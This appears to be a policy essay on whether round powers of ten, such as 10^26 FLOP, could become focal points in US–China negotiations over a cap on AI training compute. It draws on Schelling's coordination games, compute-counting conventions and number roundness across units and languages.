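# Powers of ten as focal points for negotiated limits on AI training compute

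## Training compute and the idea of capping it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the largest models it exceeds 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used figures of this size to identify models that need official attention. Some researchers want states to agree on a cap, a level of training compute that none of them will exceed. Negotiators, most likely American and Chinese, would have to choose the number. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers tend to converge on a focal point, an option that stands out to both sides, and a round power of ten such as 10^26 operations seems a natural one. Nobody appears to have tested this idea directly, so it has to be judged on related evidence from bargaining experiments, market prices, past arms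 treaties and the figures already in law.

### Counting operations

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer the word "operations" because developers might one day train with whole-number arithmetic instead. Most training currently uses floating-point numbers, and FLOP is the term in general use.

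FLOP measures the total number of operations, whereas FLOP/s measures operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance then corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week, that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Two A100s reach the same total in half a week, so a limit on the total lets a developer work slowly on a few chips or quickly on many.

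Quantities this large are usually written in scientific notation. Engineers often type 10^26 as 1e26, and 2e26 means twice as much. A power of ten is a number of the form 10^n, with n whole. Each power is ten times the one before it, a difference called an order of magnitude. Raising the exponent from 25 to 26 therefore requires ten times as many chips, ten times as many weeks, or some mixture of the two. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, developers pass a new power of ten roughly every 20 months.

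To estimate the compute of a particular training run, engineers use a rule of thumb for "dense" models, those that use all their parameters on every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that developers split the training text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations.

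Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, a single A100 would need more than 3,600 years, and 16,000 of them would need about twelve weeks. In practice it would take two or three times as long, because chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data. Newer chips are several times faster. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula counts only the active parameters.

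There is less agreement on what the total should include than on the arithmetic. Heim and Koessler found no standard method of measurement in 2024. They recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They would leave out later refinements such as fine-tuning, which added around 1% in most cases and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead includes all the compute used to improve a model before its release. Developers have since put much more compute into the later stages, so the choice now matters more. Parties to a cap would have to agree on the counting rule as well as the number.

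### Why states might limit compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before the model exists, using its planned size and the planned amount of data. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of what a model can do are a better guide to its risks, but such tests are harder to carry out and require a trained model. These tests therefore come too late for governments that want to prevent a certain kind of model from being built.

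Large training runs also need many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping such an agreement. They propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, because the supply chain is narrow, rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Each site would keep a register of how its chips were used, and inspectors would verify it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

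The A100 figure illustrates how that argument would work. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 89 million chip-hours at full speed. If inspectors could account for all but five million hours, the remainder would suffice for less than 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the limit. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a state could cheat by spreading a run over many small sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that most of the technical methods they describe still needed years of development when they wrote. They think physical access can often substitute for the missing technology if there is political will.

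Governments would have little reason to limit training compute unless it helped them predict something about the finished model. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the arithmetic skills of GPT-3, an early language model from the American company OpenAI. The smaller versions scored close to zero, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same compute over time. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they defend its use because better proxies are much harder to measure.

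### Reporting thresholds and caps

The compute figures in existing laws are reporting thresholds. A developer that crosses one takes on duties but may keep training. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the models from theft and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

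A cap forbids the training run itself if its total compute would reach or exceed an agreed level. Scher and Thiergart also call this kind of limit a "threshold", which can be confusing. They chose it partly for convenience. They suggest that states would ideally approve each dangerous project based on a detailed argument that it was safe, but the science of AI safety is too immature for that, so a compute limit serves as a substitute.

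Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds does not easily extend to caps. They want a threshold to work as a first filter that alerts regulators to a model, with any decision about restrictions left to closer examination. They allow for precautionary restrictions based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Under a cap, compute alone determines whether a model is restricted. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a reporting threshold set too low only creates paperwork for some harmless models, whereas a cap set too low makes a country give up models it could have built safely, and perhaps a military or commercial advantage with them. Governments would presumably bargain much harder over a cap than they did over a duty to report, which is a reason to be cautious about using today's legal figures to predict what rivals would accept.

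### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off for three years. Fudan University traces the official dialogue to a meeting between the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Geneva talks went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

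Pressure for more ambitious measures grew in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take the phrase to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are created. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. The executive behind the industry's pacing proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

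Later that month Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. The White House said both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version of the agreement kept to "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, warned against any drift from dialogue towards global governance (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

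Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out modest expectations for the next round. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on November 10 he hoped for an exchange of good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no specific military commitment.

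Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly proposed a numerical limit on training compute, so a US–China cap is hypothetical. The limits under discussion elsewhere mostly use other units. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that AI companies individually adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss (a model's loss after the first stage of training) and other measurements. Each company would wait at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, a rival company, and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose restricting the share of a company's computing used to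 make models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. They measure computing in hours of chip time and set no maximum for a single model.

### The problem of choosing a number

If both governments nevertheless came to want a cap on training compute, they would have a poor technical basis for choosing its level. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, with no sharp change that would suggest where to set the cap. Some abilities appear abruptly, but nobody can predict how much compute will produce the dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about where to set even a reporting threshold.

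The two sides would also want different caps. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, while Bessent insists that American companies must keep their lead. A high cap would probably suit the country with more and better chips, since it leaves room to stay ahead, while a lower cap would let the other country catch up once both reached the limit. If one side proposed 10^26 FLOP, the other could answer with 8 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26, and no test could show whether the new figure was more or less dangerous. Any number in a wide range might leave both countries better off than no agreement, so it is unclear why they would settle on a particular one.

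## What a focal point is, and what Schelling said about numbers

Many negotiations have this difficulty. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) developed his answer in three steps. He started with people who want the same thing but cannot talk, then gave them opposed interests, and finally let them talk.

### Matching without talking

When a couple lose each other in a department store, both want to meet and neither much minds where. Predicting where the other would normally go does not help much, because the other is making the same prediction about them. They need a focal point, a place so obvious that each can be confident the other has thought of it, such as the lost-and-found desk.

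Schelling put some puzzles of this type to a few dozen people in a survey he admitted was unscientific. They could not confer, and they succeeded if their answers matched.

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Call heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Choose one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three; 7 came slightly ahead of 100, with 13 third |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left |
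| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, which everyone receives if all name the same sum | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000; 38 named a power of ten |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 made the piles equal |

Two in five people trying to match on "any positive number" wrote 1, though random guesses would almost never match. Schelling noticed that people who pick a number without trying to match anyone tend to choose 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. With that many favourites, nobody can be sure which one the other person will choose. A better method is to look for a rule that gives only one answer. There is a smallest positive whole number but no largest, so 1 is the natural choice.

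The question about money bears most directly on a compute cap. Respondents could name any sum, and 38 of 41 chose a power of ten unprompted. They agreed much less on which one, and fewer than a third of them chose even the most popular, $1,000,000. Two of the three exceptions were $64 and $64,000, both famous American quiz-show prizes at the time. Negotiators looking for a cap might likewise think of powers of ten immediately but still have to choose between 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27. A small survey about dollars is weak evidence for that, but it is the closest thing in Schelling's book to a test of powers of ten.

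### When interests differ

Schelling then changed the prizes. In one game, two players again called heads or tails without talking. If both said heads, the first received $3 and the second $2. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed, and if they disagreed, they got nothing. Of the 22 people who stood to gain more from heads, 16 chose it. So did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails, giving up a possible extra dollar for a good chance of winning $2.

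In another game, two players could share $100 if they wrote down claims that added up to no more than that. Of the 40 people who tried it, 36 claimed exactly $50. A further puzzle suggests that fairness may be only part of the reason. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to raise $25 in tax between them, and each wrote down what they would pay. Twelve of the 16 respondents divided the bill in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. The incomes had made a proportional division obvious, but it no longer stood out among the extra details.

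He also asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies on a map. Each commander wanted as much land as possible, but the armies would clash unless both drew the same boundary. Fourteen people on each side drew it along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. The map also had several roads, so "follow the road" would not have identified a single boundary.

In all these games, players accept an unfavourable focal point because they see no other way to reach agreement. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes Schelling's theory as a conjecture about cases where the need to coordinate matters more than people's individual interests. Controlled experiments have since supported it mainly where interests coincide. Governments negotiating a compute cap may not put coordination ahead of their own interests. Schelling's players had one chance to agree and small sums at stake,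 whereas governments can reject a number and meet again next month. They may also believe that a bad cap would be worse for them than no cap.

### Why obvious numbers matter in open bargaining

Schelling thought people use such clues even when they can talk to each other. His example was a car salesman who works out a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 and is practically begging the customer to knock off the $7.63. Bargainers who are close to agreement offer to split the difference, sometimes even when the difference is large. Long arguments over complicated formulas end in equal shares, or in shares proportional to something simple. In the 1940s, for instance, governments discussed many ways of funding the United Nations' relief agency and settled on a contribution of 1% of national product, which was also what the United States wanted.

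Precedent and the status quo influence negotiators in a similar way. One wage or debt settlement often becomes the pattern for the next, even if the circumstances differ. Within a few years of the Second World War, several Middle Eastern oil agreements had converged on a 50–50 division of royalties. Schelling thought that once a conspicuous precedent existed, negotiators often had little desire to argue over anything else. Old borders also tend to survive, whether or not they are still relevant.

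Schelling explained this by negotiators' need for somewhere to stop. A negotiator who makes a concession has to persuade the other side that more won't follow. Someone who has demanded 60% and retreats to 50% can plausibly refuse to go further. If they retreat to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep retreating, because nothing distinguishes 49% from 48%. The only argument for stopping at 50% may be "If not here, where?", but even that argument is unavailable at 49%. By the same reasoning, a government that had proposed a cap of 4 × 10^26 FLOP could fall back to 10^26 and hold firm. If it went down to 9 × 10^25, its rival might well ask for 8 × 10^25.

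*Focal Points and Payoff Information* sets out a more formal argument. If both sides can make offers under identical rules up to a deadline, there must be a last moment when each commits to an offer without hearing the other's, which puts them back in the silent game. If both already know how that game would end, neither will accept anything worse beforehand. Real talks seldom have such a rigid deadline, so the argument shows how silent coordination could shape an open negotiation, but not that it usually does.

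Schelling conceded that the silent games alone would support only a guess about open bargaining, and that the focal point might change once people could speak. He also conceded that an equal split in a real negotiation could have other causes, such as fairness or equal power. He relied on the evidence from games and the evidence from real negotiations to reinforce each other. But for real negotiations he gave only examples, with no count of how often talks ended on an obvious number.

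Some of Schelling's examples, such as splitting the difference, are hard to apply to compute. If one government proposed 10^25 FLOP and the other 10^27, the ordinary average would be about 5 × 10^26, but averaging the exponents would give 10^26. Engineers used to thinking in orders of magnitude might find the second method natural, but the country that wanted the higher cap would have good reason to prefer the first. Equal division, which makes $50 compelling in the $100 game, does not pick out a number here either, because any cap that applies to both countries treats them equally on paper, whatever its level.

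Schelling thought negotiating skill still mattered when there was a focal point, and that much of it went into deciding how to describe the problem before the formal talks began. A committee that talks about sharing "taxes" will think of different precedents from one that talks about sharing "dues", and officials who bring figures on national income make income seem the relevant basis. A negotiator who dislikes the obvious answer can introduce complications until it is no longer obvious, much as the family details obscured the answer in the tax puzzle.

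### All-or-nothing limits

In the Second World War, the main powers did not use poison gas against each other's forces, although both sides had it. They had signed a protocol against chemical weapons in 1925, but Schelling considered the wartime restraint largely tacit, since only the threat of retaliation enforced it. He argued that no other limit would have worked as well, because "no gas" was the only one that needed no explanation. The two sides might have permitted gas against soldiers only, or only in defence, and such a rule might have been fairer, but each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind.

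Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, repeated this argument and applied it to nuclear weapons. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes his questions about partial limits. If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, why not eleven, or a hundred? If an army may bomb enemy airfields, why not bridges? The line between nuclear and conventional weapons held because everyone recognised it and expected everyone else to, even though small nuclear bombs were no more powerful than a large load of ordinary explosives. In a 2008 preface, Schelling was astonished that the line had lasted for more than 60 years.

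This part of the theory is a problem for a compute cap, because Schelling concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, and 10^26 FLOP differs from 9 × 10^25 only in degree. In his own examples, being round was not always enough to make a number a focal point. He described American neighbourhoods where residents expected a mixed population to become entirely Black, and white residents moved out because they expected others to. He thought no intermediate share, whether 10%, 30% or 60%, would give people a reason to expect the process to stop.

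His conclusion applies less strongly to a treaty. He observed that with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, whereas armies signalling by their movements needed landmarks. He also thought housing quotas could fix an intermediate share by open agreement when silent expectations could not. Two governments with a treaty text, a counting rule and inspectors could therefore hold to a figure they would never have reached tacitly. Because they would depend less on the number being obvious, there is also less reason to expect them to choose a power of ten.

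### What makes an option focal

In each of these examples, the option must be prominent and the only one of its kind, and both sides must recognise this and know that the other does too.

Prominence depends on the people involved. Most people trying to find each other in a circular field would head for the centre. In an irregular field, only people who knew some mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity, and only if they knew the other person did too. Powers of ten stand out fairly easily to engineers who write compute in scientific notation, but political leaders may need someone to explain why 10^26 is special.

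Uniqueness can matter more than prominence, because an eye-catching place doesn't help people meet if there are several like it. Schelling found that on a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one. On a map with one crossroads and many houses, most people went to the crossroads.

A negotiator who finds a figure striking gains nothing unless the other side also notices it and expects it to influence the talks. In the strict version of the theory, each side must also know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Schuessler and van der Rijt (2019), in *Focal Points in Negotiation*, regard this as too demanding for real diplomacy. They allow for options that only some participants notice at first and that become focal as people talk about them. If one country calls a river the "natural"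 border, the other learns that its rival has the river in mind and may start to treat it as the likely outcome.

Schelling did not list fairness among the features of a focal point. He thought many focal points favoured one side, and he saw even the equal split as arbitrary, attractive mainly for its mathematical neatness. Brown and Zartman, in their chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's book, do include fairness. Schelling's games suggest that people can coordinate without it, but a government that has to defend a treaty at home may find it harder to do without.

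Schuessler and van der Rijt also distinguish *salient* from *focal*, which most writers treat as synonyms. An option is salient if everyone recognises that it stands out, and several options can be salient at once. It is focal only if it stands out alone. In negotiations over the European Union's budget for 2007–2013, some governments wanted to limit each country's contribution to 1% of national income. Agreement was probably possible between about 0.9% and 1.23%. Many whole percentages are salient in general, but 1% was the only one in that range, so it was arguably focal.

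The same test applies to powers of ten. Suppose the lowest cap that both governments would accept is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest is 4 × 10^26. The only power of ten in that range is 10^26. A range from 2 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 contains none. A range contains at most one power of ten if its top is less than ten times its bottom. A wider range contains at least one and possibly several, in which case none would be focal because all would be salient. Whether 10^26 is the only power of ten in the range depends on how far apart the two governments' limits are, and they would try to hide those limits from each other.

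Even if there is only one candidate power of ten, negotiators might not settle on it. According to Schuessler and van der Rijt, negotiators usually start by hoping for something better and treat the focal option as a fallback, so each side may hold out for a long time in case the other gives way first. A side that dislikes the option can promote a different salient one to divide expectations. Negotiators may also settle slightly above or below the obvious figure to show the public that they have improved on it. This could plausibly produce a cap of 1.1 × 10^26, which would be a strange result for a calculation.

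### Why prominence works

Schelling described how people coordinate but didn't give a full theory of their reasoning, which later writers have tried to supply. The economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden distinguished three ways an option can stand out. Suppose Ann has to write the same number as Bob. If she writes 7 because it is the first number she thinks of, 7 has *primary salience* for her. If she writes it because she expects it to be the first number Bob thinks of, it has *secondary salience*. If instead she looks for a rule that would make their numbers match if they both followed it, such as "write the smallest", and so writes 1, she is relying on *Schelling salience*.

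Level-k theory extends the second of these. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about anyone else, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Suppose three people in ten would spontaneously write 7, and no more than two in ten would write any other number. Level-1 players then write 7 because it gives them the best chance of a match, and level-2 players write 7 because they expect level-1 players to. Players at every higher level choose the spontaneous favourite, so the theory can explain why so many people in Schelling's experiment wrote 1 only if 1 was already the favourite. For a compute cap, the relevant figure under this theory would be whichever one officials already have in mind, round or not.

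Philosophers have disagreed about whether following a focal point is rational. David Gauthier argued that it is, because players can reduce a choice among infinitely many numbers to a choice between "the one that stands out" and "something else", and the first is clearly the better bet. Margaret Gilbert replied that this works only if the other player simplifies the problem in the same way, which reason alone cannot guarantee. She imagined a player who dislikes anything conspicuous, in which case a sensible partner would avoid the obvious option too. A government suspicious of any figure its rival finds natural would be a real-life example.

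Team reasoning is an attempt to close this gap. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get $10 apiece if both choose A, $1 apiece if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Standard game theory does not rule out B, because a player who expects the other to choose B should also choose B. But if each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", the answer is clearly A. In the number puzzle, players who ask the same question look for the rule that would work best if both used it.

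Michael Bacharach, a game theorist who developed this account, thought people were more likely to reason as a team when they had common interests and needed each other to achieve them. As Schuessler and van der Rijt point out, countries that have just been at war will not readily think of themselves as "we". Their negotiators might, because both want to come home with a deal. The same could be true of American and Chinese officials who had spent months working together on how to count operations.

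Bacharach also stressed that people can choose only among options as they perceive them. He called a person's way of perceiving a problem a frame, and frames vary from person to person. Suppose two people must pick the same one of ten grey pebbles, and one pebble has a faint white line. Someone who sees the line should choose that pebble only if the other person is likely to have seen it too. With compute, the unit can affect which limits people notice. A negotiator who thinks in operations will notice 10^26, but one who thinks in chip time will see the same limit as about 89 million hours on an A100, which doesn't stand out.

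### Anchors, conventions and convenient numbers

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates or offers towards it. It can work on one person alone. For example, someone who hears a high asking price for a house may value the house more highly, without thinking about what other people expect. A focal point works only through expectations about someone else. The two also tend to lead to different outcomes. If a government opened with 10^26 FLOP and the talks ended at 1.7 × 10^26, the opening figure might have acted as an anchor, whereas a focal point at 10^26 would bring the talks to exactly that figure.

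The same number can be both an anchor and a focal point. In one of Schelling's games, a player proposed the letter R just before the referee cut off communication. Most people on both sides then chose R, because there was no rival proposal. The forum post *anchoring for coordination* suggests more broadly that being open to anchors is useful because it helps bargainers find an agreement both can accept. It also acknowledges that people who respond to anchors invite others to manipulate them. Rival governments would presumably be wary of a first offer for this reason.

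A convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that people keep up because others do, such as driving on the right. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces the modern theory of conventions to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 took the idea from Schelling's matching games. A focal point can settle a single encounter between strangers, whereas a convention needs a history. A focal point can also become a convention, as happened with the non-use of nuclear weapons, where each war fought without them strengthened the expectation that the next would be too. Countries have no history of capping training compute, so a first cap could not draw on a convention for such caps, though a second might well copy the first.

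Finally, some numbers are merely convenient, because short figures are easier to say and remember. Schelling acknowledged that his observations would be trivial if they concerned only the last few cents of a price. He was interested in cases where the obvious number changed how much each side got. Rounding a car's price from $2,507.63 to $2,500 changes it by 0.3%. Rounding a compute figure to the nearest power of ten can raise or lower it by a factor of about three, which is far too much for two rivals to concede for convenience. If they wanted only convenience, 2 × 10^26 or 3 × 10^26 would be almost as convenient.

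## What makes a number round

One thousand looks simpler than 1,001 only because people count in tens, which makes it a one followed by three zeros. English also has a word for it. The Babylonians counted in sixties, so 3,600 was a rounder number for them. *Round numbers* (Sigurd, 1988) proposes a formula that derives a number's roundness from a culture's number base. The formula predicts that people who count in twenties will have different intuitions about roundness from people who count in tens, and Sigurd found some evidence that they do. In this sense, a number is round when it has a short, simple form in the notation people are using. The same quantity can stop being round when the notation or the unit changes.

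Roundness also depends on the scale. Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, starts from the idea that speakers prefer expressions that are short or that refer to prominent points on a scale. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* explains that 2:45 can seem rounder than 2:40, even though only 40 is a multiple of ten, because people divide hours into quarters.

In *On round numbers*, Jansen and Pollmann studied how often different numbers appear in Dutch, English, German and French texts. They traced roundness to a preference for base numbers and for doubling and halving. In a simplified version of their test, a number scores one point if it is a single digit followed by zeros, another if it is twice such a number, and a third if it is five times such a number. By that test 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 all score three points, while 1.7 × 10^26 scores none. Ordinary roundness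 is therefore a reason to expect a cap with only one nonzero digit, but it does not favour a power of ten over twice that power.

### Powers of ten on a long scale

The case for powers of ten is stronger when quantities vary as widely as training compute does. On an ordinary chart that reaches 10^26 FLOP, every model below 10^24 would sit in the bottom 1%. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, where the labelled marks are evenly spaced powers of ten. On this axis, 3 × 10^26 falls almost halfway between the marks for 10^26 and 10^27.

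Scientific notation has a similar effect. To write a power of ten, a negotiator only has to choose the exponent. Nobody has to defend the 1 in 1 × 10^26, and people usually just write 10^26. Any other figure also needs a leading digit, and someone will ask why it is a 3 and not a 2 or a 4.

People also rely more on round numbers as quantities grow. Winter, Woodin and Lorson, in *Rounding and magnitude*, analysed every number in two large collections of English text. In the British collection, 100 appears 14,819 times, and numbers within about 10% of it appear 5.7% as often on average. For 1,000, the equivalent figure is 0.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because mentions near 1,000 are spread over many more whole numbers, but in a statistical model of both collections, round numbers also became relatively more common at larger sizes.

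Speakers use large round numbers loosely. "A million people" is seldom an exact count. *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* (Katzir and Ariel, 2026) argues that listeners nevertheless take round numbers as exact, though the largest number in its experiments was 90. An official might agree to a limit of 10^26 thinking of it as a rough size, then be surprised when inspectors object to 1.2 × 10^26. Drafters who anticipate this misunderstanding could prevent it with a few words.

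Human perception only partly explains the use of steps of ten. People tend to tell quantities apart by their ratio rather than their difference, so a scale that multiplies at each step suits them well. But a scale of doublings would suit them too, and the choice of ten comes from the way people write numbers.

### The same limit in other units

Like chip time, petaFLOP/s-days are a unit in which 10^26 FLOP doesn't look round. Engineers use this unit to measure training, and one petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. The table includes both units. For chip time, it assumes an Nvidia H100, the successor to the A100, running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The last row uses powers of two, which are the round numbers of binary computing.

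| Unit | 10^26 FLOP in that unit | Nearest round figure | That figure in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| PetaFLOP/s-days | 1.16 million | 1 million | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| H100-hours | 69 million | 100 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Powers of two | between 2^86 and 2^87 | 2^86 | 7.7 × 10^25 |

Each unit has its own natural limit, and the highest in the table is almost twice the lowest. A government that wanted a slightly higher cap could propose 100 million H100-hours and call it the obvious figure. Negotiators would have to agree on a unit before any number could stand out to both sides.

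Money is another possible unit. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 34.7 million H100-hours. This is half the figure in the table because he assumed a less precise number format that the chip processes twice as fast. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $69 million, or $104 million with the 50% Clark added for bugs and failed runs. By coincidence, 10^26 FLOP was close to a round number of dollars in 2024. The match depended on that year's prices, and Clark's estimate for older A100 chips was $119 million before any allowance for failures.

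The preferred units for computing power also change over time. The Shanghai government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that the industry increasingly judges computing power by the number of tokens customers consume rather than by FLOP/s. That measure suits companies that sell access to finished models, but it would work badly as a training limit because the computation per token depends on the size of the model. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 42 trillion training tokens, and one twice as large would reach it after about 21 trillion.

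Operations are still the most likely unit for a cap. American and European officials have already used them in law, and a count of operations does not depend on prices or on whose chips were used. Chip-hours would be awkward for two countries that use different chips, since negotiators would first have to agree on how many hours of a Chinese chip equal one hour of an H100. But some proposals, such as Dean and Larsen's, limit chip time, and if talks started from one of those, 10^26 would have no special appeal.

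### Whether both sides see the same round numbers

Even if both governments count operations, their officials may not see the same figures as round. At this scale, the International System of Units (SI) has a new prefix for every factor of a thousand, and English has a new number word. Chinese groups large numbers differently, with 万 for 10^4 and 亿 for 10^8, and speakers can repeat 亿 to form larger units.

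| Figure | SI prefix | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 yotta | 1 septillion | 亿亿亿 |
| 10^25 | 10 yotta | 10 septillion | 十亿亿亿 |
| 10^26 | 100 yotta | 100 septillion | 百亿亿亿 |
| 10^27 | 1 ronna | 1 octillion | 千亿亿亿 |
| 10^28 | 10 ronna | 10 octillion | 万亿亿亿 |

10^24 is the only figure here that starts a new unit in English, Chinese and SI, and it is far below the training compute of today's largest models. 10^27 starts a new unit in English and SI but not in Chinese. In both English and Chinese, 10^26 is a hundred of a smaller unit. It looks round only when written as a power of ten, and even then 10^25 has a slightly rounder exponent.

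Chinese publications mix these systems. Gu, a journalist reporting on China's computing capacity in 2024, gave it as 725.3百亿亿次/秒, or 725.3 "hundred 亿亿" operations a second, with the international unit EFLOPS (10^18 operations a second) in brackets. Lian (2026), in an official statistics newspaper, gave the city of Hohhot's capacity as 12.5万P, which combines the Chinese ten thousand with the SI prefix peta. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) quoted an industry vice-minister's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gave the same quantity as 1.59 million PFLOPS, citing the National Data Administration.

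These figures all describe the speed of installed machines, so they are only indirect evidence of how Chinese officials would write a training limit. A closer example is Laoyaoba's *如何知道一个人工智能系统是否会强大到构成了安全隐患*, a Chinese version of a 2024 news story about the American reporting threshold. It gives the figure as 10的26次方, "10 to the 26th power", without converting it to 亿. Exponents avoid the differences between Chinese and English number words, and engineers on both sides read them the same way.

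Journalists may find powers of ten harder to work with. ABC News' English story, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, spelled out 10^26 as 100 septillion but described it as a number of operations per second instead of a total. The Murphy Institute has a corrected version under the same title, but the Chinese text repeats the mistake. A speed of 10^26 operations per second would be about 63,000 times China's entire AI computing capacity, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 hours at full speed.

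Chinese planners do not seem to insist on powers of ten either. According to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023), six government bodies set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, up from 197 at the time. The nearest powers of ten were 100, which China had already passed, and 1,000, which would have meant a fivefold increase in about two years. With neither suitable, the planners chose a single digit followed by two zeros. Negotiators might do the same if their acceptable range contained no power of ten.

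Cultures can differ in which choice seems obvious, as well as in how they write numbers. Jackson and Xing tested this in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014), with more than 1,000 online participants, mostly from India and the United States. Two players each chose one of three outcomes and received nothing unless their choices matched. One outcome paid each player 30 cents, and each of the other two paid one player 20 cents and the other 50. Most people chose the equal outcome, but Indian players were more likely than Americans to choose an unequal one, sometimes even when they would get the smaller share. Players coordinated significantly more often, and earned more, with partners from their own population.

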